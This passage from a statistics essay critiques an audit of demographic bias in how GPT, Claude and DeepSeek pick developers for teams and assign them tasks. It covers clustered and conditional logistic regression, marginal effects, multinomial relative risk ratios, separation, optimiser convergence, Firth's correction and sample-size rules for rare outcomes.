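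| GPT, she/her | 0.79 | −4.5 | 0.49 | 75% |
| Claude, Nigeria | 1.39 | 4.6 | 0.51 | 76% |
| GPT, Nigeria | 1.46 | 5.1 | 0.63 | 82% |
| DeepSeek, Brazil | 1.54 | 5.6 | 0.79 | 90% |
| DeepSeek, they/them | 0.18 | −9.2 | – | – |

The finding about "she/her" therefore disappears if GPT made the same decision on more than three-quarters of candidates from one run to the next. That seems likely, because language models in other audits usually repeated their choices. The "she/her/they/them" developer, apparently the only one, fits this pattern, with ten selections out of ten. This would have had a probability of 0.6% if GPT had picked the developer independently in each run with a probability of 60%. One developer isn't enough to establish ρ for the other 999, but it could be calculated directly from the data. ρ is high if most developers were picked either in nearly all the runs or in hardly any.

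The result for "they/them" holds in all three models, even at ρ = 1. Whether the country effects hold depends on how consistent each model was.

Before fitting the models, the researchers removed the columns that identified the run and the group, which they considered uninformative. But an auditor needs the group column to compute cluster-robust standard errors. Clustering by group is better than clustering by developer because the ten people in a group also affect one another's chances. With the 100 groups in the data, the method usually works reasonably well for common categories.

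### Competing for six places

A model that must pick exactly six of ten people can't judge each candidate separately, because picking one leaves only five places for the other nine. If the model picked at random, the outcomes of any two people in a group would have a correlation of −1/9, because the total is always six and so has no variance. This correlation makes the true standard error of a comparison between two countries only about 5% larger than the ordinary one.

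The quota has a larger effect on what the regression predicts. Suppose a skill doubles a candidate's weight in the model's choice. If one person in the group has the skill, the model picks that person 75% of the time. If all ten have it, the model picks each of them 60% of the time, because it still picks only six. An ordinary logistic regression has no term for the competition, so it predicts the same probability for a person with the skill in both groups.

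Conditional logistic regression solves this by taking the number of places as given and modelling which set of people the model picks. The probability that it picks a particular set S of six is

P(S) = exp(sum of xᵢβ over the people in S) / sum of exp(sum of xᵢβ over the people in T), for every possible set T

Here xᵢβ is candidate i's score, the weighted sum of that person's predictors. There are 210 ways to choose six people from ten, so the denominator has 210 terms. Anything that raises or lowers all ten scores equally cancels out, so the regression doesn't need an intercept for each group.

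This formula gives the 75% in the example. Of the 210 sets, 126 include the person with the skill and 84 do not. Each set with that person has weight 2 and each set without them has weight 1, so the probability is 252/(252 + 84).

Ignoring a quota makes the coefficients too large. The error is largest when the language model chooses between two people. If one has twice the weight of the other, the model picks that person two times out of three. The odds of being picked are then 2 for one candidate and 1/2 for the other, so an ordinary regression gives an odds ratio of 4, the square of the correct ratio. With six places for ten people, the coefficients are only about 11% too large when effects are small. GPT's odds ratio of 1.46 for Nigeria would fall to about 1.41. Conditional regression is therefore the better method for this study, but it would probably not change the main findings.

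R's survival package and statsmodels can both fit it, with each run of each group as one stratum (a set of candidates who compete with each other). The repeated runs still need clustering by group, and a person the model always picks still has an infinite coefficient.

If the model ranks the candidates, an auditor can use a rank-ordered logit, which treats the ranking as a series of choices: the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used it to recheck how five newer models ranked applicants, and no demographic gap became significant.

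### Comparing odds ratios between models

It is tempting to read across a row of the first table and conclude that GPT and Claude, with odds ratios of 0.04 for "they/them", are more biased than DeepSeek, with 0.18. But odds ratios from different models are not on a common scale. Suppose a language model in effect gives each candidate a score and picks those above a threshold:

score = xβ + σ × (random variation)

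Here σ is the size of everything that affects the score but is missing from the regression, including chance. The coefficients of a logistic regression estimate β/σ. The regression can't estimate β and σ separately, because multiplying the whole score and the threshold by ten would leave every decision unchanged.

Suppose two models subtract one point from the scores of the same group, but σ is 1 for one model and 2 for the other. The penalty is the same, but the odds ratios are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−0.5) = 0.61. DeepSeek's larger odds ratio for "they/them" could therefore mean that it penalises these candidates less, or that its choices depend more on chance or on parts of the biography that the predictors don't capture. Non-collapsibility creates the same difficulty, because the omitted predictors may affect one model's choices more than another's.

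Average marginal effects are usually easier to compare. To calculate one for "they/them", the auditor predicts each row's probability of selection with the pronouns set to "they/them" and then to "he/him", and averages the differences. The result is in percentage points, and leaving out an unrelated predictor barely changes it. If the models selected 60% of candidates who use "he/him", the published odds ratios would imply that GPT and Claude select about 5% of those who use "they/them" and DeepSeek about 21%, which are gaps of 55 and 39 points. The gap for "she/her" under GPT would be about 6 points.

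An auditor still can't work out the hidden penalty from these figures. In the example with equal penalties, a candidate with a 50% chance of selection would drop to 27% under one model and 38% under the other, so the marginal effects differ too. An auditor who cares about the candidates should prefer marginal effects, because they describe what happens to them. Selection decisions alone can't show whether two models share the same internal preference.

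Selection rates also make the country results easier to read. Each group has two candidates from each of five countries, and six of the ten are selected, so the countries' selection rates must average 60%. If the candidates are otherwise alike across countries, that average and the odds ratios determine each country's rate. The odds ratios for the United Kingdom come from the published comparisons between countries.

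| Country | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 53% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 58% | 56% | 56% |
| Brazil | 65% | 64% | 59% |
| India | 57% | 63% | 60% |
| Nigeria | 64% | 64% | 67% |

With the United States as the reference category, DeepSeek seems to favour three countries, but going by the rates, one could equally say it disfavours two. For GPT, only Nigeria stands out, and the other four countries are within about 4 points of each other.

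The quota also complicates marginal effects. The standard calculation sets every candidate's country to Nigeria, which would give GPT a predicted selection rate of about 67%, or nearly seven of the ten candidates for six places. A better calculation changes one candidate's country at a time, leaves the other nine candidates as they are, and uses the conditional model to find that candidate's new probability of selection.

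To test whether two models differ, an auditor should put both models' decisions in one dataset, estimate the difference between their marginal effects, and cluster the standard errors by group. All three models judged the same candidates, so comparing them this way is more precise than comparing separate audits. Two models don't necessarily differ just because an effect is significant for one and not the other.

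### List position and other missing influences

The regressions have no predictor for a candidate's position in the list. Position affected the choices in the hotel audit by Baig and colleagues, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* measured its effect on rankings of four applicants for jobs, loans and medical care. Each racial group appeared equally often in each position, so the effect of position could be separated from that of race. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so the results do not establish that position had the larger effect.

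A common conversion multiplies standard deviations by 1.81 to get log-odds, which would turn the position effect of 0.094 into an odds ratio of about 1.19. That would not be negligible next to the odds ratio of 1.27 for "he/him" against "she/her" under GPT. The comparison is rough, because the models were different and a list of ten may produce a stronger or weaker effect than a list of four.

If *Once Upon a Team* shuffled each list before every run, a developer's position in the list only adds random variation to the results. If it shuffled each list once and reused it, a developer near the top had the same advantage in all ten runs. This would raise ρ, and repeating the runs would not average the advantage out. The distortion would be worst if the lists were arranged by country, because each country's coefficient would then include the effect of its place in the list. The code could show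 how the lists were ordered. A new audit can avoid the problem by shuffling the candidates in every run and adding a dummy variable for each position but one.

The biographies are a more serious problem because each developer's pronouns always appeared with the same real biography, and the regression controls only for crude summaries of it. The 20 to 30 "they/them" biographies could easily have something else in common that may have affected the models' choices. The coefficient is therefore an adjusted association, however small its p-value.

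Even in an experiment with invented applicants, differences between applications can be mistaken for an effect of the names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested reworded instructions, and under one new wording, applicants with Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 standard deviations lower than those with White names. This happened because a flawed schedule had paired the Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under both sets of names, the effect of the new wording was −0.01.

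The same approach would work for pronouns. An auditor could take the 1,000 profiles, change only the pronouns, and run each version in the same group and the same position. This would show whether the models exclude "they/them" candidates because of their pronouns, which is the study's most striking claim and the one its regressions support best. An earlier experiment with ChatGPT, which *Once Upon a Team* built on, did this with locations and found that changing only the location could change who was recruited. All 3,000 team selections cost about $30, so repeating the study with swapped pronouns would be cheap.

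## Language models assigning tasks in fifteen categories

GPT, DeepSeek and Claude also had to assign each of the six developers they picked one task from a list of 56. *Once Upon a Team* sorts these tasks into categories, such as coding, clerical work and version control, and uses multinomial logistic regression to test whether developers' pronouns and country affect the category of task they get. The study reports 15 categories but names only 14, which contain all 56 tasks. Its most striking ratios are 30 and 48, and it reports that the fitting algorithm's convergence was "sometimes imperfect".

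### One equation for each category but one

Each row is now one task given to one selected developer, with up to 6,000 rows per model. The researchers chose coding as the reference category because it was the most common. Every other category k has its own equation for the logarithm of its probability relative to coding's:

log(pₖ/p_coding) = ηₖ = βₖ₀ + βₖ₁x₁ + βₖ₂x₂ + …

Since the probabilities must sum to one, these equations determine all of them:

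p_coding = 1/(1 + Σ exp(ηⱼ)) and pₖ = exp(ηₖ)/(1 + Σ exp(ηⱼ))

The sums run over every category except coding. Suppose there are only three categories, and a developer's η is −0.69 for organising and −1.79 for clerical work. The exponentials are 0.5 and 0.167, so the denominator is 1 + 0.5 + 0.167 = 1.667, and the probabilities are 0.6 for coding, 0.3 for organising and 0.1 for clerical work.

The study appears to use 17 features of the biography, seven pronoun groups and four countries. With an intercept, that makes 29 coefficients per equation, and 14 equations have 406. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithm of the probability of each task's actual category, and at its maximum

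Σ (yᵢₖ − pᵢₖ)xᵢⱼ = 0

for every category k and predictor j, where yᵢₖ is 1 if row i has category k and 0 otherwise. As with yes-or-no outcomes, each pronoun group's fitted number of tasks in a category equals the actual number.

An auditor could instead run a separate logistic regression for each category against all the others. Whitaker, Beranger and Sisson (2019) describe this one-versus-rest method in *Logistic regression models for aggregated data* and point out that its coefficients are not comparable with those of the multinomial model. Its predicted probabilities also may not sum to one.

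### Taking a task off the list

In the multinomial model, the ratio of two categories' probabilities is exp(ηⱼ − ηₖ), which doesn't involve any other category. Removing a third category from the list should therefore leave the ratio unchanged. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is often unrealistic when two categories are close substitutes.

The study's documentation category and "supportive" work are probably substitutes, because supportive work includes writing documentation. The table shows invented probabilities for one developer before and after an auditor removes documentation from the list.

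| Category | Full list | Without documentation, according to the model | Without documentation, if supportive work replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Organising | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Documentation | 20% | – | – |
| Supportive | 10% | 12.5% | 30% |

The multinomial model divides documentation's 20% share among the other categories in proportion to their size. If the language model treats supportive work as the closest substitute for documentation, the multinomial model predicts far too small a share for supportive work.

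Violating the assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives does little harm in an audit that gives every case the same list and only compares groups. With only group dummies as predictors, a multinomial regression reproduces each group's shares exactly. The assumption matters when an auditor predicts what would happen with a different list, or pools decisions made with different lists. The best check is to remove a category from the prompt and run the language model again. Deleting that category's rows from the old data is not a substitute, because the language model chose from the full list when it made those decisions. If the assumption fails, a common alternative is a nested logit, which groups similar categories.

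### A ratio of 2 for a probability that fell

An exponentiated multinomial coefficient is called a relative risk ratio. When a predictor rises by one unit, a category's probability divided by the reference category's is multiplied by this ratio. The ratio can be above 1 even if the category becomes less likely, because the reference category's probability may fall by a larger proportion.

Suppose one group's probabilities are 0.6 for coding, 0.3 for organising and 0.1 for clerical work, and another group's are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Organising is half as likely as coding in the first group and as likely as coding in the second, so with coding as the baseline its relative risk ratio is 2. The ratio is above 1 even though organising is less likely in the second group, because the probability of coding is proportionally lower still.

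The choice of reference category can reverse the apparent direction of an effect:

| Category | Change in probability | Ratio, coding as reference | Ratio, organising as reference | Ratio, clerical as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.6 to 0.2 | – | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Organising | 0.3 to 0.2 | 2 | – | 0.11 |
| Clerical | 0.1 to 0.6 | 18 | 9 | – |

All three versions give the same predicted probabilities. An auditor can convert one into another by subtracting coefficients. Calculating the standard error of a difference also requires the covariance between the two coefficients, which published tables rarely include.

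*Once Upon a Team* wrongly explains a ratio of 2 for British developers as meaning that they are twice as likely to get a given task as to get coding. If Americans were eight times as likely to get coding as organising, a ratio of 2 for organising would mean that British developers were still four times as likely to get coding. In describing its results, the paper often drops the comparison with coding and treats any ratio above 1 as a greater likelihood of getting the task.

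Average marginal effects avoid both mistakes. They give a change in percentage points for every category, including the reference, and the changes sum to zero.

### What the published ratios imply

The study concludes that clerical, communicative and supportive tasks went disproportionately to developers who use "she/her" and to Nigerians, but its published ratios for "she/her" relative to "he/him" suggest otherwise. The table gives most of these ratios, with those significant at the 5% level in bold.

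| Category | GPT | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 0.65 | **0.14** | **0.07** |
| Supportive | 0.14 | **0.16** | 0.47 |
| Organisational | **0.66** | **0.19** | **0.24** |
| Requirements | **0.46** | **0.03** | **0.15** |
| Information-seeking | 0.92 | **0.21** | **0.35** |
| Intellectual | 0.47 | 0.04 | **0.12** |
| Software | 1.20 | 0.82 | **0.30** |
| General software | 1.00 | 0.51 | **2.22** |

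Every ratio for clerical and supportive work is below 1. A category's share can rise even when its ratio is below 1, but that is unlikely here. With DeepSeek's ratio of 0.14, "she/her" developers could have a larger clerical share than "he/him" developers only if their coding share were more than seven times that of "he/him" developers. That is impossible if "he/him" developers were assigned coding more than 14% of the time.

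All of DeepSeek's published ratios for "she/her" are below 1, which suggests that it assigned more coding to these developers than to otherwise similar "he/him" developers. This would be wrong only if it assigned them much more communicative work, documentation or version control, for which the main results give no ratios.

The claim about Nigerians has similar problems. GPT's clerical ratio relative to Americans is 0.26 for Nigerians and 4.01 for Brazilians. DeepSeek's ratio for Nigerians in software tasks is 12.

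Some of the significant results are probably due to chance. Eleven pronoun and country dummies in 14 equations give 154 tests per model, so about eight would be significant at the 5% level even if pronouns and country had no effect. The researchers also compared each group's coefficients across categories, and say they used the Bonferroni correction for these tests. The 14 categories other than coding form 91 pairs for each group, so a difference needs a z-value of about 3.46 to be significant after the correction. Only one of the 36 comparisons published for GPT is that large.

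The task data also include only developers whom the language model had already selected. If GPT selects about 5% of the developers who use "they/them", those few may have unusual biographies, and their tasks are weak evidence of what the others would have been assigned. Adding "not selected" as another outcome category would keep all the candidates in the regression and show how pronouns relate to both selection and task assignment.

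### The decisions behind ratios of 30 and 48

GPT's ratio for "he/they" in clerical tasks is 30.1, and DeepSeek's for "they/them" in software tasks is 48. The published results do not include confidence intervals for these ratios or the number of tasks used to calculate them, but the selection results allow rough estimates.

For GPT, the published comparisons between pronoun groups imply a standard error of about 0.33 for the "he/they" coefficient in the selection regression. If GPT selected 68% of this group, as its odds ratio suggests, that standard error corresponds to about 43 rows, since 1/(43 × 0.68 × 0.32) is about 0.33². The same calculation gives 34 rows for DeepSeek and 41 for Claude. With ten rows per person, the group probably has about four developers, and GPT gave them fewer than 30 tasks.

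The significance level gives a clue to how many of those tasks were clerical. The study reports a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01 for the ratio of 30.1, so the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is between 1.03 and 1.32. Even with the smaller standard error, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 4 to 228. In a simple table of counts, a standard error this large would mean that the group had only one or two tasks in either the clerical or the coding category, although adjusting for other predictors also adds somewhat to the standard error.

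Suppose the four developers received two clerical tasks and two coding tasks, and GPT gave "he/him" developers one clerical task for every 30 coding tasks. The relative risk ratio would be 30. If one of the two clerical tasks had been a coding task, the ratio would have been 10. Both clerical tasks could also have gone to the same person in different runs.

The ratio of 48 seems to rest on more data. DeepSeek selected roughly a fifth of the 20 to 30 developers who use "they/them", for 40 to 60 tasks over the ten runs, though these could have gone to only a handful of people whom DeepSeek picked repeatedly. The ratio might also be large because the group got hardly any coding tasks, in which case one coding task more or less could halve or double the ratio. However, the study found that the group's software coefficient is clearly larger than its supportive one (z = 3.28), so a lack of coding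 tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Claude's clerical ratio for "he/they" is even larger, at 49.2, but not significant. Its standard error must therefore be at least 2, which is too large for an ordinary table in which "he/they" developers have at least one task in both categories and "he/him" developers have several in each. Either other predictors overlap strongly with these pronouns among the clerical tasks, or the true estimate is infinite and 49.2 is where the optimiser stopped.

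### One empty category is enough

In a multinomial model, separation can affect a single category. Suppose no "he/they" developer gets a version control task. Lowering this group's coefficient in the version control equation makes the tasks the group did get more probable and doesn't change the probabilities for other developers. The coefficient therefore goes to minus infinity, while the other coefficients may all stay finite.

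More generally, the data are separated if some set of coefficients scores every row's actual category at least as high as every other category, and strictly higher in at least one comparison. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that the same geometric criterion decides whether finite estimates exist in multinomial, ordinal and ranking models, and that a single linear program can check it. Here each row requires 14 comparisons, which makes 84,000 inequalities with 406 unknown coefficients. Many of the inequalities are duplicates, which the paper notes don't change the answer, so the auditor can list each developer once for each category they received. For the same reason, repeating the runs cannot remove separation unless a developer gets a task in a category they hadn't received before.

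The researchers report that they found no perfect separation, but it probably occurred in at least two of their three multinomial models. Apparently only one developer had the pronouns "she/her/they/them", and that developer got ten tasks from GPT and one from DeepSeek. For this group, at least four of the 14 or 15 task categories must therefore be empty in GPT's data, and all but one are empty in DeepSeek's. Many categories are probably also empty for "they/them" in GPT's data, since GPT gave that group only about 10 to 15 tasks.

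Claude apparently never picked the "she/her/they/them" developer. If the researchers kept the dummy variable for that developer, it would be a column of zeros in Claude's task data. This is exact collinearity, so the variable's 14 coefficients could take any value without changing the likelihood.

An auditor can use a tool for binary outcomes to test each category against all the others for separation. A positive result implies separation in the multinomial model, but a negative result is inconclusive, because Whitaker and colleagues define separation differently for binary and multinomial regression. For example, if three tasks divide a plane of two skill scores like equal slices of a pie, a multinomial model can identify every task perfectly with three scores, one per task, but no straight line separates one slice from the other two. An auditor can run the full multinomial test in the R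 package divoRce by setting the model to "bcl", for baseline-category link, as Rusch and colleagues explain.

### When the reference category is empty

The choice of reference category affects how many coefficients become infinite. In this invented example, an auditor compares two groups.

| Group | Coding | Software | Clerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 0 |

With coding as the reference, the ratios for B are 1.9 for software and 0 for clerical work, so only one coefficient is infinite. With clerical work as the reference, both coefficients are infinite because B has no clerical tasks. Changing the reference doesn't affect the data or the predicted probabilities. The comparison between software and coding is also still finite, but the auditor would have to recover it by subtracting one huge, imprecise number from another.

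A common category is therefore usually a good reference, and the researchers' choice of coding was sensible. But a category that is common overall may still be empty in a small group. Tabulating the tasks by pronoun group and category before fitting a model would show whether this has happened.

### How BFGS climbs

BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, replaces the exact curvature in Newton's method with an estimate that it updates at every step:

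1. Start with all coefficients at zero and a rough guess H for the inverse of the curvature, usually the identity matrix.
2. Multiply H by the slope to get a direction and a proposed step.
3. Shorten the step if the log-likelihood would not rise enough.
4. Take the step, and record the change in the coefficients, s, and the fall in the slope, d.
5. Update H so that it would have predicted this step correctly, meaning that Hd = s.
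6. Repeat until the slope is close to zero or the iterations run out.

The update in the fifth step is

new H = (I − ρsdᵀ)H(I − ρdsᵀ) + ρssᵀ, with ρ = 1/(dᵀs)

where I is the identity matrix. With one coefficient, this reduces to s/d. Take the group from the first example, with 60 candidates selected out of 100. At a log-odds of zero, the slope is 10. With H = 1, BFGS proposes a step of 10, which is far too long, and a simple version that halves the step until the log-likelihood rises would accept 0.625.

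| Iteration | Log-odds | Slope | Updated H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.625 | −5.14 | 0.0413 |
| 2 | 0.413 | −0.18 | 0.0428 |
| 3 | 0.4053 | 0.005 | – |

After one step, H is close to 1/24 (0.0417), the correct value at the maximum. But with 406 coefficients, each step measures the curvature in only one direction, so BFGS can need 406 steps even on a perfectly parabolic surface.

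The units of the predictors also matter, because the identity matrix treats a one-unit change in every coefficient alike. Biography length is measured in words, while sentiment ranges from −1 to 1. If their standard deviations were 10 and 0.2, the curvature would be about 2,500 times as great for length as for sentiment, and BFGS would take many short steps before making much progress on sentiment. The units also make some ratios look large. DeepSeek's clerical ratio for sentiment is 46, but that is for a one-unit rise, which is half the scale. A rise of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of clerical work to coding by only 1.47.

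### Why stable estimates are weak evidence

The log-likelihood of multinomial logistic regression is concave, meaning that it curves downwards or is flat in every direction, so the fitting algorithm can't get stuck on a lower peak as it can with more complicated models. If the algorithm fails to converge, the likely causes are an iteration limit, badly scaled predictors, collinearity and separation. *Tail variation and separation in reference-ratio categorical regression* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) proves that, within a broad family of models for unordered categories, only multinomial logistic regression has a concave log-likelihood for every dataset.

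An iteration limit is a good candidate here. In statsmodels, which the researchers may have used, the default limit for this model is 35 iterations, far fewer than the number of coefficients.

The researchers defended their results by reporting that the estimates stayed stable across iterations, kept their direction and approximate size, and had a satisfactory log-likelihood. All of this can be true under separation. A common stopping rule requires the average slope per row to be below 0.00001, which is a total slope of 0.06 for 6,000 rows. Suppose GPT gave "he/him" developers one version control task for every 30 coding tasks, and gave "he/they" developers 11 coding tasks and no version control tasks. With a ratio of 1, the model would predict 11/30, or about 0.37, version control tasks for the "he/they" group. The slope is the actual number, which is zero, minus the predicted number, so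 BFGS can stop once the prediction falls below 0.06.

At that point the ratio is 0.16, which looks like an ordinary result, although the maximum likelihood estimate is zero. Moving the coefficient all the way to minus infinity would raise the log-likelihood, which is probably around −10,000 for so many tasks, by only another 0.06. The only obvious sign of trouble would be the standard error of about 4.

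Coefficients can have stable signs and a stable ratio even when their sizes are meaningless. In Kosmidis's example with 100 observations, R's optimiser met its stopping rule with coefficients of 63 and 132, although both true estimates are infinite. The outcome depends on the first predictor plus twice the second, so the second coefficient stays about twice the first however long the optimiser runs.

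### Finding the cause

The first thing to check is the size of the log-likelihood's gradient where BFGS stopped. For a dummy variable, the gradient is the difference between the actual and predicted numbers of tasks, so it is easy to judge. If the regression predicts 40 organisational tasks for Nigerians and they were assigned 45, the optimiser stopped too early.

The next step is to divide each numeric predictor by its standard deviation and fit the model again with a much higher iteration limit. Rescaling changes the units of the coefficients but not the maximum or the predicted probabilities. If the predictions change noticeably, at least one of the two fits did not converge.

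The auditor can then start Newton's method from the BFGS solution. Near a finite maximum, Newton's steps shrink quickly, for example from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001. Under separation, at least one coefficient keeps moving by about 1 at every step. If some predictors are exactly collinear, the information matrix has no inverse and the method can't take an ordinary step.

Each eigenvalue of the information matrix measures the curvature of the log-likelihood along its eigenvector, so the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the combination of coefficients that the data determine least well. An eigenvalue near zero can come from either collinearity or separation. To tell them apart, the auditor can move the coefficients both ways along that eigenvector. The log-likelihood stays the same in both directions if there is exact collinearity, but with separation it rises slightly in one direction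 and eventually falls in the other.

| Check | Stopped too early | Exact collinearity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest slope | Clearly different from zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Newton's steps | Shrink quickly | Have no unique solution | One coefficient keeps moving by about 1 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, after rescaling | Settles above zero | Zero | Shrinks at every step |
| Linear program | No separation | No separation | Separation |

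Real data can have several of these problems at once, and Claude's task data may be an example. An auditor may well run the linear program first if the dataset is small enough.

The study's low variance inflation factors don't rule out collinearity in the task regressions. If the researchers computed them from all the candidates, the factors would not show that a pronoun group disappears when the data include only selected developers. They also would not show overlap within a rare category.

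### Bias-reduced multinomial fits

Firth's correction extends to multinomial regression with the same penalty. If the only predictors are group dummies, the correction amounts to adding half a task to every combination of group and category. In the example with an empty clerical category, B's counts become 12.5, 18.5 and 0.5, and A's become 50.5, 40.5 and 10.5.

| Category | Coding as reference | Clerical as reference |
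|---|---|---|
| Coding | – | 5.2 |
| Software | 1.8 | 9.6 |
| Clerical | 0.19 | – |

All the ratios are now finite, and the two columns agree. For example, dividing 9.6 by 5.2 gives 1.8, the ratio of software to coding in the first column. The columns agree because changing the reference category only replaces the coefficients with sums or differences of them, and Kosmidis explains that Firth's estimates carry over exactly under such a change.

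Median bias reduction, a newer alternative to Firth's correction, aims for estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low. However, its results can change slightly with the choice of reference category. In the example with 100 observations, subtracting one median-corrected coefficient from the other gives −7.00, but fitting the difference directly gives −7.23. Firth's correction doesn't have this problem and is the better choice for most multinomial audits.

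The penalty has a stronger effect with many categories, however. Adding half a task to each of 15 categories gives every group 7.5 artificial tasks. That would be negligible next to the thousands of tasks that went to "he/him" developers, but it is more than a quarter of the number GPT gave to the "he/they" group. The "she/her/they/them" group seems to consist of one developer, and the correction would add 7.5 artificial tasks to the ten real ones that GPT gave this developer and to the one that DeepSeek gave.

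## Simulations of rare outcomes and small categories

Firth's correction keeps an estimate finite when a group has few decisions in some category, but it adds no information about the group. Statisticians have used simulations to estimate how many decisions a regression needs. For a long time the usual answer was ten events per variable, where an event is a case with the rarer outcome. That ratio is a poor guide for audits because the precision of a comparison between groups depends mainly on the smallest outcome counts in those groups.

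### The smallest counts determine the precision

Suppose an AI system flags 6 of 300 applicants from group A as possible fraud and 3 of 300 from group B. The odds ratio is (6 × 297)/(294 × 3), or 2.0. The variance of its logarithm is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

1/6 + 1/294 + 1/3 + 1/297 = 0.507

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.71, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.5 to 8.2. The nine flagged applicants account for almost 99% of the variance. With ten times as many unflagged applicants and the same nine flagged, the interval would barely change, running from 0.5 to 8.1. With ten times as many applicants in both groups, it would narrow to between 1.3 and 3.1.

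Unflagged cases add so little precision that an auditor who pays for each review can review all the flagged cases and only a random sample of the rest. Keeping one in ten of the unflagged applicants would raise the standard error only from 0.71 to 0.75. Sampling by outcome changes the intercept of a logistic regression but not the odds ratios.

The formula can also be used to plan the sample size. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true log odds ratio must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Here that requires eight times the data, or about 2,400 applicants in each group.

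### Where the rule of ten came from

The rule comes from research on heart patients. *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable in Logistic Regression Analysis* (1996), by Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues, used data from a trial in which 252 of 673 patients died, or 36 deaths for each of seven predictors. They fitted a logistic model to the full data and used it to generate artificial samples with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 deaths per predictor, 500 samples for each value. They found no major problems at 10 or more deaths per predictor, but below 10 they found biased coefficients, unreliable confidence intervals and a higher rate of statistically significant effects in the wrong direction.

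Ten was thus the lowest value they tested that worked, but they tested nothing between 5 and 10, and every sample came from the same trial with the same true effects. Later simulations gave results that conflicted with theirs and with each other. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007), in *Relaxing the Rule of Ten Events per Variable in Logistic and Cox Regression*, found acceptable results in many situations with fewer than ten events per variable. *Performance of Logistic Regression Modeling* (Courvoisier, Combescure and colleagues, 2011) reported substantial problems in many situations even when there were more than ten.

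Researchers still use the rule of ten events per predictor, but it is easy to misapply. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* describes a study whose sample size was based on ten patients per predictor instead. Only 18 of the 115 patients had the outcome, which left three events for each of the six predictors. An auditor can make the same mistake by counting rows of data instead of events.

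### Why van Smeden and colleagues found no rationale for it

Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No Rationale for 1 Variable per 10 Events Criterion for Binary Logistic Regression Analysis*, tried to explain why the earlier simulations disagreed. They generated 10,000 datasets for each of 465 scenarios. In the first part of the study they used continuous predictors, so that separation hardly ever occurred. They varied the events per variable from 6 to 150, the sample size from 24 to 1,200, the number of predictors from one to four, and the true odds ratio from 1/4 to 4.

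Whenever a predictor had a real effect, the maximum likelihood estimate of its coefficient was too far from zero on average. This happens because the logarithm of a small count falls more when the count drops than it rises when the count grows by the same amount. If chance lowers an expected count of 3 to 1, its logarithm falls by 1.10, but if chance raises it to 5, its logarithm rises by only 0.51. When two groups are compared, the logarithm of the smaller count is therefore too low on average, which exaggerates the gap between them.

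This bias persisted at every number of events per variable, with a little remaining even at 150. It also depended on the size of the true effect, the number of predictors and the total sample size. The bias averaged 7.8% of the true coefficient at 15 to 30 events per variable in one set of scenarios, but 4.8% at 12 to 18 in another set, where most samples had more cases without the event.

For an auditor, random error matters more than this bias. At 6 to 10 events per variable, the average bias was 0.07 on the log scale, while the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.41. Firth's correction removed nearly all the bias but reduced the typical error only to about 0.35.

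The second part of the study concerned separated datasets, which earlier researchers had usually deleted. Deletion hides the bias of maximum likelihood because it removes the samples with the most extreme estimates. In the fraud example, if the true rates are 2% and 1%, about one sample in 20 has no flagged applicants in group B, so its odds ratio is infinite. If a researcher deletes these samples, the average log odds ratio is within 0.01 of the true value, 0.70, and maximum likelihood appears unbiased. If the researcher keeps them and counts each zero as one half, the average is 0.78.

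Van Smeden and colleagues showed how much the handling matters by simulating datasets with only four events and four non-events each, where the true coefficient was 1.39.

| Datasets deleted | Share deleted | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Those that a test for separation detects | 8.1% | 0.57 |
| Those with an odds ratio above 50 or below 1/50 | 16.6% | 0.19 |
| Those that don't converge under R's default rule | 5.1% | 1.67 |
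| Those that don't converge under a looser rule | 0.3% | 17.5 |
| Those that don't converge under a stricter rule with 50 iterations | 0.1% | 41.3 |
| None, with Firth's correction | 0% | 0.01 |

Peduzzi and colleagues deleted datasets on which the model did not converge, as did Vittinghoff and McCulloch, while Courvoisier and colleagues used the limit of 50 on the odds ratio. Their conclusions about the rule therefore depended partly on how they cleaned their simulations. The studies also used different effect sizes, sample sizes and numbers of predictors. Van Smeden and colleagues did not rerun them, so they could not say how much each difference affected the conclusions. They concluded that the evidence for a threshold of ten is weak, which does not mean that small samples are safe.

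### What has replaced the rule

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model*, recommend calculating the sample size for each model instead. One of their examples, a model for venous thromboembolism, needs at least 23 events per coefficient. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model Using Multinomial Logistic Regression*, give the main formula as

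n = Q/((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Q is the number of coefficients, excluding the intercept. S is the factor by which an analyst must shrink the coefficients to predict new cases well, and the usual target is 0.9. R² is the Cox–Snell R², which measures how much the predictors improve the fit. Its maximum depends on how common the outcome is, and Pate and colleagues suggest assuming 15% of that maximum without a better estimate. With 20 coefficients, this assumption gives the following.

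| Share of cases with the event | Cases needed | Events | Events per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,498 | 749 | 37 |
| 10% | 2,409 | 241 | 12 |
| 1% | 11,225 | 112 | 6 |

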